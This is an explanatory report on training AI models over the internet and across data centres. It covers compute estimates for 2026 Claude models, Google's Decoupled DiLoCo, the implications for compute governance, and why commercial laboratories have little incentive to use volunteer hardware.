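Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some of these models were the most capable at the time. The total includes compute for reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum.

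Outsiders had assumed much higher figures. Just before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Both figures may be right, because "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

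| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Marin 535B (planned) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (upper limit) | 10²⁶ | 210 |
| Sacks's figure for leading models | 10²⁷ | 2,100 |
| Data centre worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6,300 |

Measured against a typical Claude model, the gap is therefore at most about 200-fold, not 1,000-fold. But Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If other well-funded laboratories lack those methods, a volunteer project probably does too, and would need far more than 10²⁶ FLOP to match a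 typical Claude model.

Some of the missing knowledge concerns reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Volunteers' machines are well suited to generating the answers that reinforcement learning needs, but someone still has to design the training problems and scoring methods.

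The Marin run in the table used donated computing, but it is not volunteer training. Marin is an open research project that began at Stanford University. In August 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, helped by a gift of computing from the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive (Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026)). The run uses 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each for about three months, according to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is 792 chips, about six times as many as in a typical round of Covenant-72B, and the run uses about six times the compute over a similar period. A project that only wants free computing may find it easier to persuade one rich donor than thousands of small ones.

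### The case for much larger runs

The supply of hardware gives some reason for optimism. The calculation above requires only one AI chip in a hundred, and Pluralis filled its 60 places within two days and did not report paying participants. No organizer of an open run has yet reported how many people would join without a limit on places.

Communication needs have also fallen faster than models have grown. Epoch AI calculates that, compared with INTELLECT-1, sending 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of the numbers would cut the remainder by a factor of four. A model eight times larger could therefore be trained with the same traffic. Because compute grows with the square of model size, that model would use 64 times the compute. Sending updates while the chips keep computing would allow the model to double in size again, bringing the total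 to 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is too generous, because training a larger model in the same time takes more machines, which finish their inner steps sooner and leave less time for each transfer. Epoch AI corrects for this when it considers overlapping, but not compression. With both corrected, the model could be about nine times larger and the compute about 85 times greater, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is still ten times the compute used for Covenant-72B, and SparseLoCo compresses updates far more than eightfold. For participants with good servers, bandwidth no longer looks like the main limit.

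The methods behind DiLoCo and SparseLoCo are also public, and Pluralis has published Agora's code. Toth and Oprisa see decentralised training as a direct way to counter the concentration of computing power. They argue that networks of small participants could train capable models if developers can divide training into tasks that fit consumer hardware. Their own BlockTrain results show that this condition is far from met, since the model got worse with every finer division.

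Volunteer projects may also not need to match the leading companies. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), a Decentralization Research Center report by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, draws on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. It found that frontier-scale training and chip manufacturing are still concentrated, but judged that the alternatives do not depend on reaching the frontier. Epoch AI expects training runs over the internet to be moderately behind the frontier and to produce larger open models than they do now.

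### The case against

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on ordinary computers, because the internet is too slow and unreliable and the amount of data the computers must exchange grows with the size of the model (Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). His colleagues are more optimistic about bandwidth, but they assume that organisers can combine techniques that nobody has yet tested together at scale.

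Folding@home's crowd illustrates how memory and the penalty for many nodes would limit volunteer training. At 20 tokens per parameter, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 420 billion parameters. At 12 bytes per weight, one copy takes 5 terabytes, or 209 home cards with 24 gigabytes each. On the generous assumption that all 280,000 volunteers had such cards, they could hold about 1,340 copies. Each copy would be a pipeline of about 200 machines, each in a different home, and a single layer of a model that size may not fit on one card.

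Keeping 1,340 copies aligned also costs quality. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb for added nodes, the loss is about fourfold:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 4.1 ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At Folding@home's old peak speed, volunteers would achieve about twice what Marin plans to do with 792 chips. If every volunteer had a card as fast as an RTX 4090, they would be about seven times faster and, with the same fourfold penalty, would achieve about 13 times what Marin plans. The penalty may well be smaller for large models. Even with no penalty, a run at the old speed would reach only a fifth of the upper limit for most Claude models of 2026. A run with the best home cards and no penalty could pass that limit if the cards rarely had to wait for data.

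Sceptics also point out that owners of the best chips can earn more by using them for other work. Kryś and colleagues note that fast memory makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which makes them too expensive for most would-be participants. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can also adopt any improvement in low-communication training.

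The evidence favours the optimists' view that the training methods can scale, but also the sceptics' doubt that volunteers can supply enough hardware. A run ten times the size of Covenant-72B looks achievable with paid servers. A run on home machines at the scale of a leading model would need hundreds of thousands of volunteers with top gaming graphics cards, working together in a way that nobody has tried with more than a few dozen home machines at once.

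### Rules that depend on large data centres

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on governments knowing where the largest clusters of chips are. A data centre big enough to train a leading model is hard to hide because it is visible from satellites and draws an enormous amount of power. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could now arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption of large, identifiable sites "increasingly fragile" and suggests that it could fail within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

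Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. They said that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even if they spread it over many buildings. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases, and firms that rent out computing know who their large customers are. Heim and Pilz also argued that hidden sites would need conspicuous new fibre cables. This last argument is now weaker because low-communication methods work over existing connections. Kryś and colleagues add that a developer could split a run between cloud providers, and that data exchanges as rare as INTELLECT-1's, one every 38 minutes, would be hard to recognise.

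These arguments mostly concern a single developer who wants to avoid attention. An open volunteer run must advertise to find participants, so an inspector could join it, but stopping it could be harder. Kryś and colleagues describe a future network with no central operator, in which a government would find nobody to hold responsible and no machine whose removal would end the run. No such network existed when they wrote in 2025, and the main runs of 2026 still had organisers. Pluralis alone ran two stages of its model, and Covenant AI's team adjusted its run by hand, so a government could have ordered either company to stop.

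Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that rules based on data centres cannot control models small enough to train over the internet. At present that limit is near 5 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the thresholds under discussion. Anthropic once described a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ because the higher threshold could miss capable models. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers. Covenant-72B's training compute would have to grow 21-fold to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but a run as fast as Folding@home's peak would pass that threshold in under 50 days.

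Better algorithms could matter more than bigger networks, because they lower the compute needed for a given ability. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on the level at which abilities become dangerous. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that newer methods would cut this to 10²⁶. That is still about 200 times the compute used in the largest internet run so far.

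Controls on the chips themselves depend less on where the chips are. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful, because low-communication training changes how developers can connect their chips but does not reduce the number they need. They suggest that these controls also cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers, which slow internet links cannot replace.

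## What commercial laboratories do with training spread over several sites

Companies with their own data centres also study ways to train over slow links. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, the method behind several of the internet runs, and in April 2026 Google published a new version, Decoupled DiLoCo, for hardware that it controls. Its main purpose is to keep training going when chips fail, and tolerance of slow links is a side benefit.

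### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

In standard training all the chips move in lockstep, so one failure can stop every one of them. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds:

31.5 million seconds ÷ 1.2 million chips ≈ 26 seconds

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, limit the damage by dividing the chips into independent groups. Training then goes like this:

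1. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own text, without waiting for the others.
2. After every inner step, the group reports to a central program, the synchroniser, how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each part of the model.
3. The synchroniser merges one of the model's 24 fragments per step, so each fragment's turn comes every 24 steps. It waits only until a minimum number of groups have reported. In most of the experiments that number was one.
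4. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that slower groups can join. It then merges their copies of the fragment and takes an outer step with momentum, as in DiLoCo. Groups that have failed count for nothing in that merge.
5. It sends the result to all the groups, which have kept training in the meantime. Each group replaces its own version of the fragment with the merged one.

The extra wait doesn't slow training as long as the whole exchange fits into two inner steps:

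spare time = 2 × (length of a step) − (time to reach the minimum) − (time to merge and send)

The synchroniser has 5 seconds to spare if a step takes 5 seconds, the first report arrives after 1 second and merging takes 4 seconds. It can use part of the spare time to wait for more groups.

Groups that have done more work count for more:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Each group's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. If one group processes 8 million tokens in 8 steps, and another that has lost half its chips processes 4 million in the same number of steps, their weights are 8 and 2 (in units of a million tokens times a million tokens per step), so the weakened group has a quarter of the other's influence. This rule is safe only because Google runs every group. The groups count their own tokens, so a dishonest volunteer who claimed ten times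 as many would get a hundred times the weight.

The merge also corrects a problem with plain averaging, which shrinks the updates. Updates from different groups point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel, and the average of M updates of length 1 has a length of about 1/√M, or a quarter with 16 groups. Google's method averages the lengths and the directions separately, which keeps the merged update at full length. In a test with 16 groups and a 2-billion-parameter model, using this method for everything except the token table raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5, and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

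A group that has been away for a long time copies the current weights and optimiser averages from a healthy group. It stores the merged fragments that arrive during the transfer and applies them once the transfer is complete. The transfer has to finish within 24 of the synchroniser's steps, whereas a new worker in Pluralis's run needed 500 steps before its weights counted. Google's groups can catch up faster because their connections are far better.

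### Tests with simulated failures

Google simulated clusters of up to 2.4 million chips, but the experiments used only about a thousand. The table shows the share of chip time that went into useful training if each chip fails once a year.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, unable to continue without the failed chips | 72% | 27% | 18% |
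| Standard training that drops failed chips and continues | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 groups | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Eight groups with 1.2 million chips in total did as well as one group with 150,000, because each of the eight has an eighth of the chips and so fails an eighth as often as a single group of 1.2 million would. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88 per cent for eight groups with the 27 per cent in the first row. The second row is the fairer comparison, because Google already has software that drops failed chips and continues training.

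Chips also seem to fail less often in practice than in Google's simulation. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's newest cluster now averages more than 54,000 GPU hours per interruption, or about six years for each chip. The figure for Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 419 interruptions, works out to about 51,000. Meta plans to expand the cluster to roughly a million GPUs, which at this rate would be interrupted about every three minutes. Interruptions were about as frequent in Google's simulation with only 150,000 chips, where dividing the chips into eight groups raised useful time from 88 to 98 per cent.

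This gain is much smaller than it appears from the headline figures, but on a million GPUs ten percentage points are equivalent to 100,000 GPUs. The estimate is rough because the two companies use different hardware and the time lost to each failure matters as much as the number of failures. Meta already achieved more than 85 per cent useful time in pre-training its latest models, on a smaller cluster.

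Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested whether training in independent groups made models worse by comparing Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight groups, with standard training at three model sizes. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

| Parameters | Tokens | Text, standard | Text, decoupled | Images, standard | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
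| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper concludes that the method matches standard training at every size. The text scores did match, but the image scores were lower in all three comparisons. Longer training seems to close the gap. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 52.1 on images with Decoupled DiLoCo and 50.6 with standard training. Simulated failures also did little harm. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens scored 69.8 on text with and without them.

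The number of groups matters more. Going from 4 groups to 16 lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's scores from 55.9 to 54.5 on text and from 36.8 to 33.6 on images. Google can stop at 8 or 16 groups because each can contain thousands of chips. A volunteer network cannot limit the number of groups this way if every participant is a separate group.

### Older chips and idle chips

Google also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of its AI chips at once, with four groups on each. The slowest groups were 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 per cent of variation.

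| How the synchroniser waits | Useful time | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| For one group only | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| For one group, plus the extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Merging as soon as one group sent its results kept the chips busy but made the model worse. Waiting slightly longer before merging avoided almost all of that harm. The result is only weak evidence about home hardware, where one machine may be ten times as fast as another.

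In another test, extra groups joined a base of four and left again in a simulated cycle of day and night, as they might if a company used chips that its customers leave idle at night. The extra groups were available for half of the work. When they doubled the computing power, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75 per cent of the normal time, while standard training took 2 per cent longer than normal because it had to stop and reorganise at every change. When they quadrupled the computing power, Decoupled DiLoCo took 62 per cent of the normal time and standard training took 80 per cent.

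Doing half of the work at normal speed and half at double speed takes 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the normal time, and doing the second half at quadruple speed brings the total to 0.625. These results match Google's figures so closely that Google probably calculated its times rather than measuring them. The experiment is still the closest that Google's work comes to volunteer computing, because machines join and leave every day, but Google owns them all.

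### Training across regions

In one test over real distances, Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups in four parts of the United States, with one group in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Douillard says the links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed he describes as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centres.

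If the run used the same 24 fragments as the other experiments, the sizes at 16 bits per number were roughly:

One fragment: 12 billion / 24 × 16 bits = 8 gigabits

Whole model: 12 billion × 16 bits = 192 gigabits

At 5 gigabits per second, a fragment takes 1.6 seconds to send, and the whole model takes 38. The groups could keep computing while they sent a fragment, and the run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data centre. Standard training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

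Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run across regions would reserve more bandwidth for it. They report only this run's speed, so the evidence about model quality comes from the smaller models.

In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model training across eight data centres with steps of one second, standard training needed a bandwidth of 198 gigabits per second for the chips to spend 95 per cent of their time computing. Decoupled DiLoCo, sending 4-bit numbers, needed 0.84 gigabits per second. Sending 2-bit numbers raised the loss by 32 per cent in a separate test. SparseLoCo also sends 2-bit numbers, but its error feedback makes up for the information lost in rounding.

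The required bandwidth falls as steps get longer, to 0.17 gigabits per second with five-second steps. With steps of about 15 seconds, it would fit within 60 megabits per second, Epoch AI's figure for a home uplink. But each home would then need a machine that could hold the whole model, which takes 60 gigabytes at 12 bytes per weight.

Even between continents, bandwidth can be a bigger constraint than distance. Suppose a company trained a 32-billion-parameter model at two sites 9,000 miles apart, joined by a link of 25 gigabits per second. Light in a fibre would need at least 70 milliseconds to cover that distance, but a full update at 16 bits per number would take about 20 seconds to send. If the sites exchanged an update after every step, their chips would be idle for long periods unless each step took at least as long as sending the update, even though the link would be about 400 times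 as fast as the home uplink.

### Private fibre

The largest developers usually avoid the problem by building faster links. Meta's new cluster, Prometheus, occupies many buildings at one site in New Albany, Ohio. Lee and colleagues write that miles of fibre join hundreds of thousands of GPUs into "a single machine", and that the planned million GPUs will also work in lockstep.

Google has joined whole sites in this way. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the company had two main clusters of data centres, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. The second included three sites about 15 miles from each other and another about 50 miles away, and Google was upgrading their fibre. The computing researcher Lockwood records that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has said Google trained Gemini across several sites. A signal travels 50 miles in about 0.4 milliseconds, so standard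 training remains practical if the links carry enough data.

Other companies are working on training over longer distances. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a study of private training networks, Epoch AI reports that Microsoft wants to link large AI data centres in different regions to train models together. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Li, Yu and Wu (2026), from Harvard and Meta, write that it is becoming impractical to put all the chips for a training run in one building or even one region. In experiments and simulations, their method made training across sites up to 65 per cent faster than with a production set-up.

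Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that, by November 2026, power and cooling limits were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres. Google and the network suppliers Cisco and Marvell were working on links between regions.

### A ten-gigawatt run

Epoch AI studied whether a developer could spread a ten-gigawatt training run over many sites. Ten gigawatts would supply about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and few places could provide that much power. Epoch AI therefore chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre near each one, all connected by a private network with 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

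The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days. This takes 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange. Even if computing stopped during each one, the exchanges would add only five days.

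Meeting that limit takes links of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second:

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

The signal's journey through the fibre adds 0.024 seconds, for a total of about 0.22. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, and 100 million times that of the home uplink. Yet the network is a small part of the bill:

| Item | Cost |
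|---|---|
| Fibre and its installation | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Construction of the data centres | $90 billion |
| Servers with AI chips | $150 billion |

This plan uses ordinary data parallelism, with a full exchange of gradients after every step. Low-communication training would need far less bandwidth, but even a free network would cut the total cost by less than 0.2 per cent. A company building on this scale can buy the bandwidth that volunteers lack.

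Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers to enlarge single sites to several gigawatts before they spread one training run over distant regions. Every long link adds a possible failure, and separate sites need separate permits, workers and materials. A large single site also suits any training method, including future ones that may need more communication. At the time of the study, the developer Crusoe was planning a site in Wyoming that could eventually reach ten gigawatts. Meta's decision to put a million GPUs at one site in Ohio also fits the prediction.

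The main reason to spread training over several sites is power. Requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts to the US grid take more than 55 months to process. Electricity companies also hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and smaller customers would be easier to replace. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their use for about 22 hours a year, but this capacity is scattered.

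### What the companies' motives appear to be

Google's arguments for Decoupled DiLoCo are mostly about getting more work out of hardware it already has. The method divides chips into independent groups, so the others keep running when one fails, even if they are all in the same building. New chips reach different sites at different times, and the method lets Google use old and new ones together. Its low bandwidth requirement matters most for using idle chips at sites with no fast connection reserved for training. The need for power explains why companies join sites with private fibre, but it does not explain why Google developed the method, because standard training also works between sites if the fibre is good enough, and the fibre costs little compared with the chips.

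This account of Google's motives relies on what the company chose to publish. Its failure simulator can use records from real clusters, but for the paper the researchers arbitrarily chose a rate of one failure per chip per year. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the method would save Google in practice. Douillard calls the method practical for "production-level" pre-training, but neither he nor the paper names a released model that Google trained with it.

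Other companies' silence is equally hard to interpret. A laboratory that relied on low-communication training might keep it secret as a competitive advantage, and one that had tried it without success would have little reason to say so. If any laboratory has calculated the cost of a volunteer run and rejected the idea, it has not published the calculation, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from publicly available figures.

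## Why commercial laboratories have little reason to use volunteers

At current prices, a laboratory could have done the same training as the Pluralis-8B run on rented chips for about $74,000. This estimate is based on the run's speed and its efficiency relative to a data centre, both reported by Avraham and colleagues.

### The same training on rented chips

The run processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that its cards could nominally perform, or 63 per cent of the data-centre figure. The data-centre figure must therefore be about 6.67 tokens. An H100 has a nominal speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so:

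6.67 × 989 ≈ 6,600 tokens per second for one H100

170,000 ÷ 6,600 ≈ 26 H100s

26 × 40 days × 24 hours ≈ 25,000 chip-hours

This slightly overstates the work. At 170,000 tokens per second, the run would have processed 587 billion tokens in 40 days, but it processed only 500 billion because it started slowly and lost speed twice, once when a middle stage lost many machines and once when too few trainers were running. At 6,600 tokens per second per chip, 500 billion tokens take 21,000 chip-hours.

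However, the baseline was a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Pluralis-8B needed about 62 billion operations per token, 28 per cent more than the usual estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters. If the H100s processed tokens proportionally more slowly, the work would take 27,000 chip-hours. Another estimate uses the run's total of 3.08 × 10²² FLOP and assumes that the chips reach 40 per cent of their nominal speed, as Meta's did for Llama 3 405B. This gives about 22,000 chip-hours.

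The rental price of an H100 was $2.95 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). In October, it was $2.74 in completed rentals and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Price per H100-hour | 21,000 hours | 25,000 hours | 27,000 hours |
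|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | $58,000 | $69,000 | $74,000 |
| $2.95 | $62,000 | $74,000 | $80,000 |
| $3.53 | $74,000 | $88,000 | $95,000 |

At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $74,000 on computing in about a minute.

### What the contributed machines saved

Contributors did perhaps 35 per cent of the arithmetic after the run opened, which is the work of about nine H100s. Sixty contributed machines ran at a time, so each saved about 44 cents an hour in H100 rental. Together they saved roughly $22,000 over the five weeks or so that they took part.

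The main cost to the owner of an idle card is electricity. A home computer that draws half a kilowatt while training costs 7.5 cents an hour to run at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 15 cents an hour at twice that price. Both figures are well below 44 cents, so truly idle hardware can do useful work for less than the price of a data-centre chip.

The comparison changes if someone has to rent the card. Two versions of the RTX PRO 6000, one of the cards contributors used, typically rented for $1.38 to $1.46 an hour in mid-November, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*.

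| Cost per machine per hour | |
|---|---|
| Electricity at home | $0.08 to $0.15 |
| Lowest advertised rents for contributors' types of card | $0.06 to $0.29 |
| H100 rental that the average contributed machine replaced | $0.44 |
| Typical rent of an RTX PRO 6000 | $1.38 to $1.46 |

The lowest rents are the cheapest single offers in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, so a company could not expect to rent thousands of cards at those prices. The RTX PRO 6000 is faster than the average contributed card, but even if it did twice as much work, it would replace only 88 cents' worth of H100 rental.

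Pluralis also had to supply 44 machines of its own. Their nominal speed matches the RTX PRO 6000's, and renting 44 of those cards for 40 days would cost about $60,000 at typical rates. That is nearly the price of training the whole model on H100s, and it excludes the computers that ran about 745 trainers. Pluralis had no reason to keep this cost down because it was testing its software under difficult conditions, but a laboratory trying to cut costs would have saved little this way.

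If 280,000 volunteered graphics cards, as many as Folding@home had at its peak, each replaced 44 cents' worth of rental per hour, they would save a laboratory about $300 million in 100 days. This estimate is generous because it ignores the loss of quality from keeping so many copies of a model in sync. Even so, the saving would be less than 3 per cent of what Anthropic spends on computing in that time.

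### More efficient hardware

Epoch AI thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet because they can afford to build data centres that do the work more efficiently. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, replies that scattered machines have cost advantages too. A data centre typically spends about 40 per cent of its operating budget on cooling, which home computers don't need. Small sites can use cheap power from landfill gas or surplus renewable energy. Idle time also matters less when the owner bought the computer for something else.

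The last point is the most convincing, because a volunteer's idle card costs the laboratory nothing. The argument about cooling is weaker. Sixty home machines drawing half a kilowatt each use 30 kilowatts, while the nine H100s that could replace them use about 6. Even if servers and cooling tripled that figure, the data centre would still use less electricity. Cheap power from landfill gas is useful only if somebody installs computers beside the landfill, which means building a small data centre rather than using volunteers' home machines.

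A company could also try to save money by buying ordinary chips and leaving out the expensive network between them. At 63 per cent efficiency, it would need 1.59 times as many chips to do the same work, so it would save money only if the network made up more than 37 per cent of the cluster's cost. Epoch AI estimates that the links between sites make up less than 0.2 per cent of the cost of a ten-gigawatt project. The network inside a cluster costs more, but the companies do not publish its share.

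Long considers cost secondary. Customers can easily switch to a better model, so the developer of the best one can recover a high training cost from many more users. If scattered machines can form a larger computer than any company owns, they can train the best model, even if inefficiently.

But the figures Long uses to support this favor paying participants over relying on unpaid volunteers. Folding@home peaked at 1.2 exaFLOP per second by Long's measure, while Meta alone planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, capable of about 350 exaFLOP per second. Bitcoin's network did exceed Meta's, using an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, but Bitcoin pays its miners.

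### The cost of delay

If customers quickly move to the best model, as Long argues, a late model is worth less. Pluralis-8B took 40 days to train. The same training would take about two days on 512 H100s, the number Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3. A laboratory could then correct a mistake and start again while the volunteer run was still in its first week.

More volunteers would make a run faster, and they can start sooner than a new data centre because, as Long points out, their machines need no construction permits. That could matter to a laboratory without a cluster, but most laboratories can rent chips, and an organiser that depends on volunteers cannot be sure when enough will arrive. The Covenant-72B run attracted too few participants to keep to its original schedule, even though they were paid.

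### Weights, methods and data

Participants can use any code, data or weights they receive from the network for their own purposes. Long and colleagues call this the main economic problem of open training networks. In methods such as DiLoCo, every participant holds the entire model and could sell access to it as soon as training ends.

Pipeline parallelism reduces this risk, but contributors still need to know the training methods. Those methods may be worth more to a leading laboratory than any single set of weights, because a competitor who learned them could use them for every later model.

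Decentralised training might let a laboratory train on private data that it cannot buy. Kryś and colleagues consider this a possible advantage over conventional training, and mention conversations, measurements from cars and security camera recordings, whose owners hesitate to hand them to AI developers. Training could take place where the data is, so that only updates to the model are sent out. This would give laboratories a reason to work with hospitals or car makers, but much less reason to recruit people with gaming computers.

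### Security and liability

A laboratory that has promised to protect its weights from theft cannot keep that promise if strangers hold them. It would also be responsible to its customers for a model that strangers helped train, and if a participant planted a backdoor, a customer might find it before the company did.

A company can manage some of this risk by identifying every node, checking its calculations and excluding participants who misbehave, or by using outside machines only on models that are already public. Each precaution either adds to the cost or limits what the volunteers can do, and renting chips from an established provider avoids the problem.

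A network without a central operator might appeal to someone who wants to avoid regulation, but a commercial laboratory puts its name on its models, so it would be easy to hold responsible.

### Participants who can leave

A cloud provider sells a fixed number of chips for a fixed period, but volunteers can switch off their computers at any time, and several may do so together. Many machines left the Pluralis run at around step 40,000, and Avraham and colleagues suggest that the cause could have been an operator's decision, a provider's outage or a network fault. A single operator with many machines can cause a sudden loss of computing power even when hundreds of others are taking part.

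Pluralis's waiting list shows that a popular project can replace volunteers who leave, as long as others are waiting to join. About half of the successful applicants later rejoined.

This worked for a small project with far more applicants than places, but a run that required every available volunteer would have no waiting list. The company could pay people under contract to stay, but they would then be suppliers, and it would have to compare their prices with those of cloud providers.

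### Clusters that also do other work

When a training run ends, a laboratory can use its cluster to serve customers, generate training data or test new ideas. A volunteer network is less versatile. Long and colleagues cite a system called Petals, which runs a 70-billion-parameter model on scattered machines at up to 6 tokens per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes nearly three minutes.

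Volunteers could still help by taking over some of the training, which would free the cluster for customers. The work best suited to them is generating answers for reinforcement learning. Small experiments would also suit home computers, since each one can run on a single graphics card. However, sharing experiments with volunteers would reveal what the laboratory is trying to find out, and their computers would need a copy of the model's weights to generate answers.

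A laboratory short of computing power can first use idle time on its own chips, which avoids the risks of involving outsiders. Google has simulated this approach.

### Donating to a company that keeps the profit

A commercial laboratory would also need volunteers willing to pay for the electricity to train a model that it would then sell to them. SETI@home volunteers paid for their own electricity too, but they were contributing to non-commercial research.

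At half a kilowatt and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, taking part in the Pluralis run for five weeks would cost each person only about $60 in electricity. Some people might pay that much to follow their machine on a public leaderboard. Long and colleagues doubt that volunteers would cover the cost of training the largest models, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. They consider large collaborations economically infeasible unless contributors can recover their costs.

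Demand for places in the Pluralis run was high, but some of it probably came from people who hoped for a later share in the model. One successful applicant in ten waited two days or longer, and the longest wait was 11 days. Many of the machines looked like rented servers, though, and renting an RTX PRO 6000 for five weeks at the typical price would have cost about $1,200, which is a lot to pay for only a place on a leaderboard.

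Publishing the weights gives donors a better reason to help, because they can use the model themselves and nobody can take it away. It also removes the worry about theft. Developers that already publish their models therefore have the fewest objections to using volunteers, although those about cost and delay still apply.

When a model's weights are open, everyone gets the model, including people who contributed nothing, so each person can reasonably leave the expense of training to others. A company cannot charge much for access to a model that its competitors can run for free, so it has little income to share with the contributors.

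### From donation to rental

Covenant AI pays participants in its network's cryptocurrency instead of relying on goodwill. But owners who are paid for the use of their chips may rent them to someone else who pays more. The network therefore has to compete with other buyers in the rental market, and it has to use the chips well enough to afford the market price.

Covenant-72B shows how expensive this can be. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates, each with at least eight B200 chips, over about 80 days of training:

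24.4 × 8 × 80 days × 24 hours ≈ 375,000 chip-hours

Renting a B200 cost $6.75 an hour in September 2026, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and $9.52 in late November, according to EconoTimes. At these prices, renting the participants' chips would cost $2.5 million to $3.6 million. Doing the same 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP on H100s running at 40 per cent of their nominal speed would take 337,000 chip-hours and cost about $1 million.

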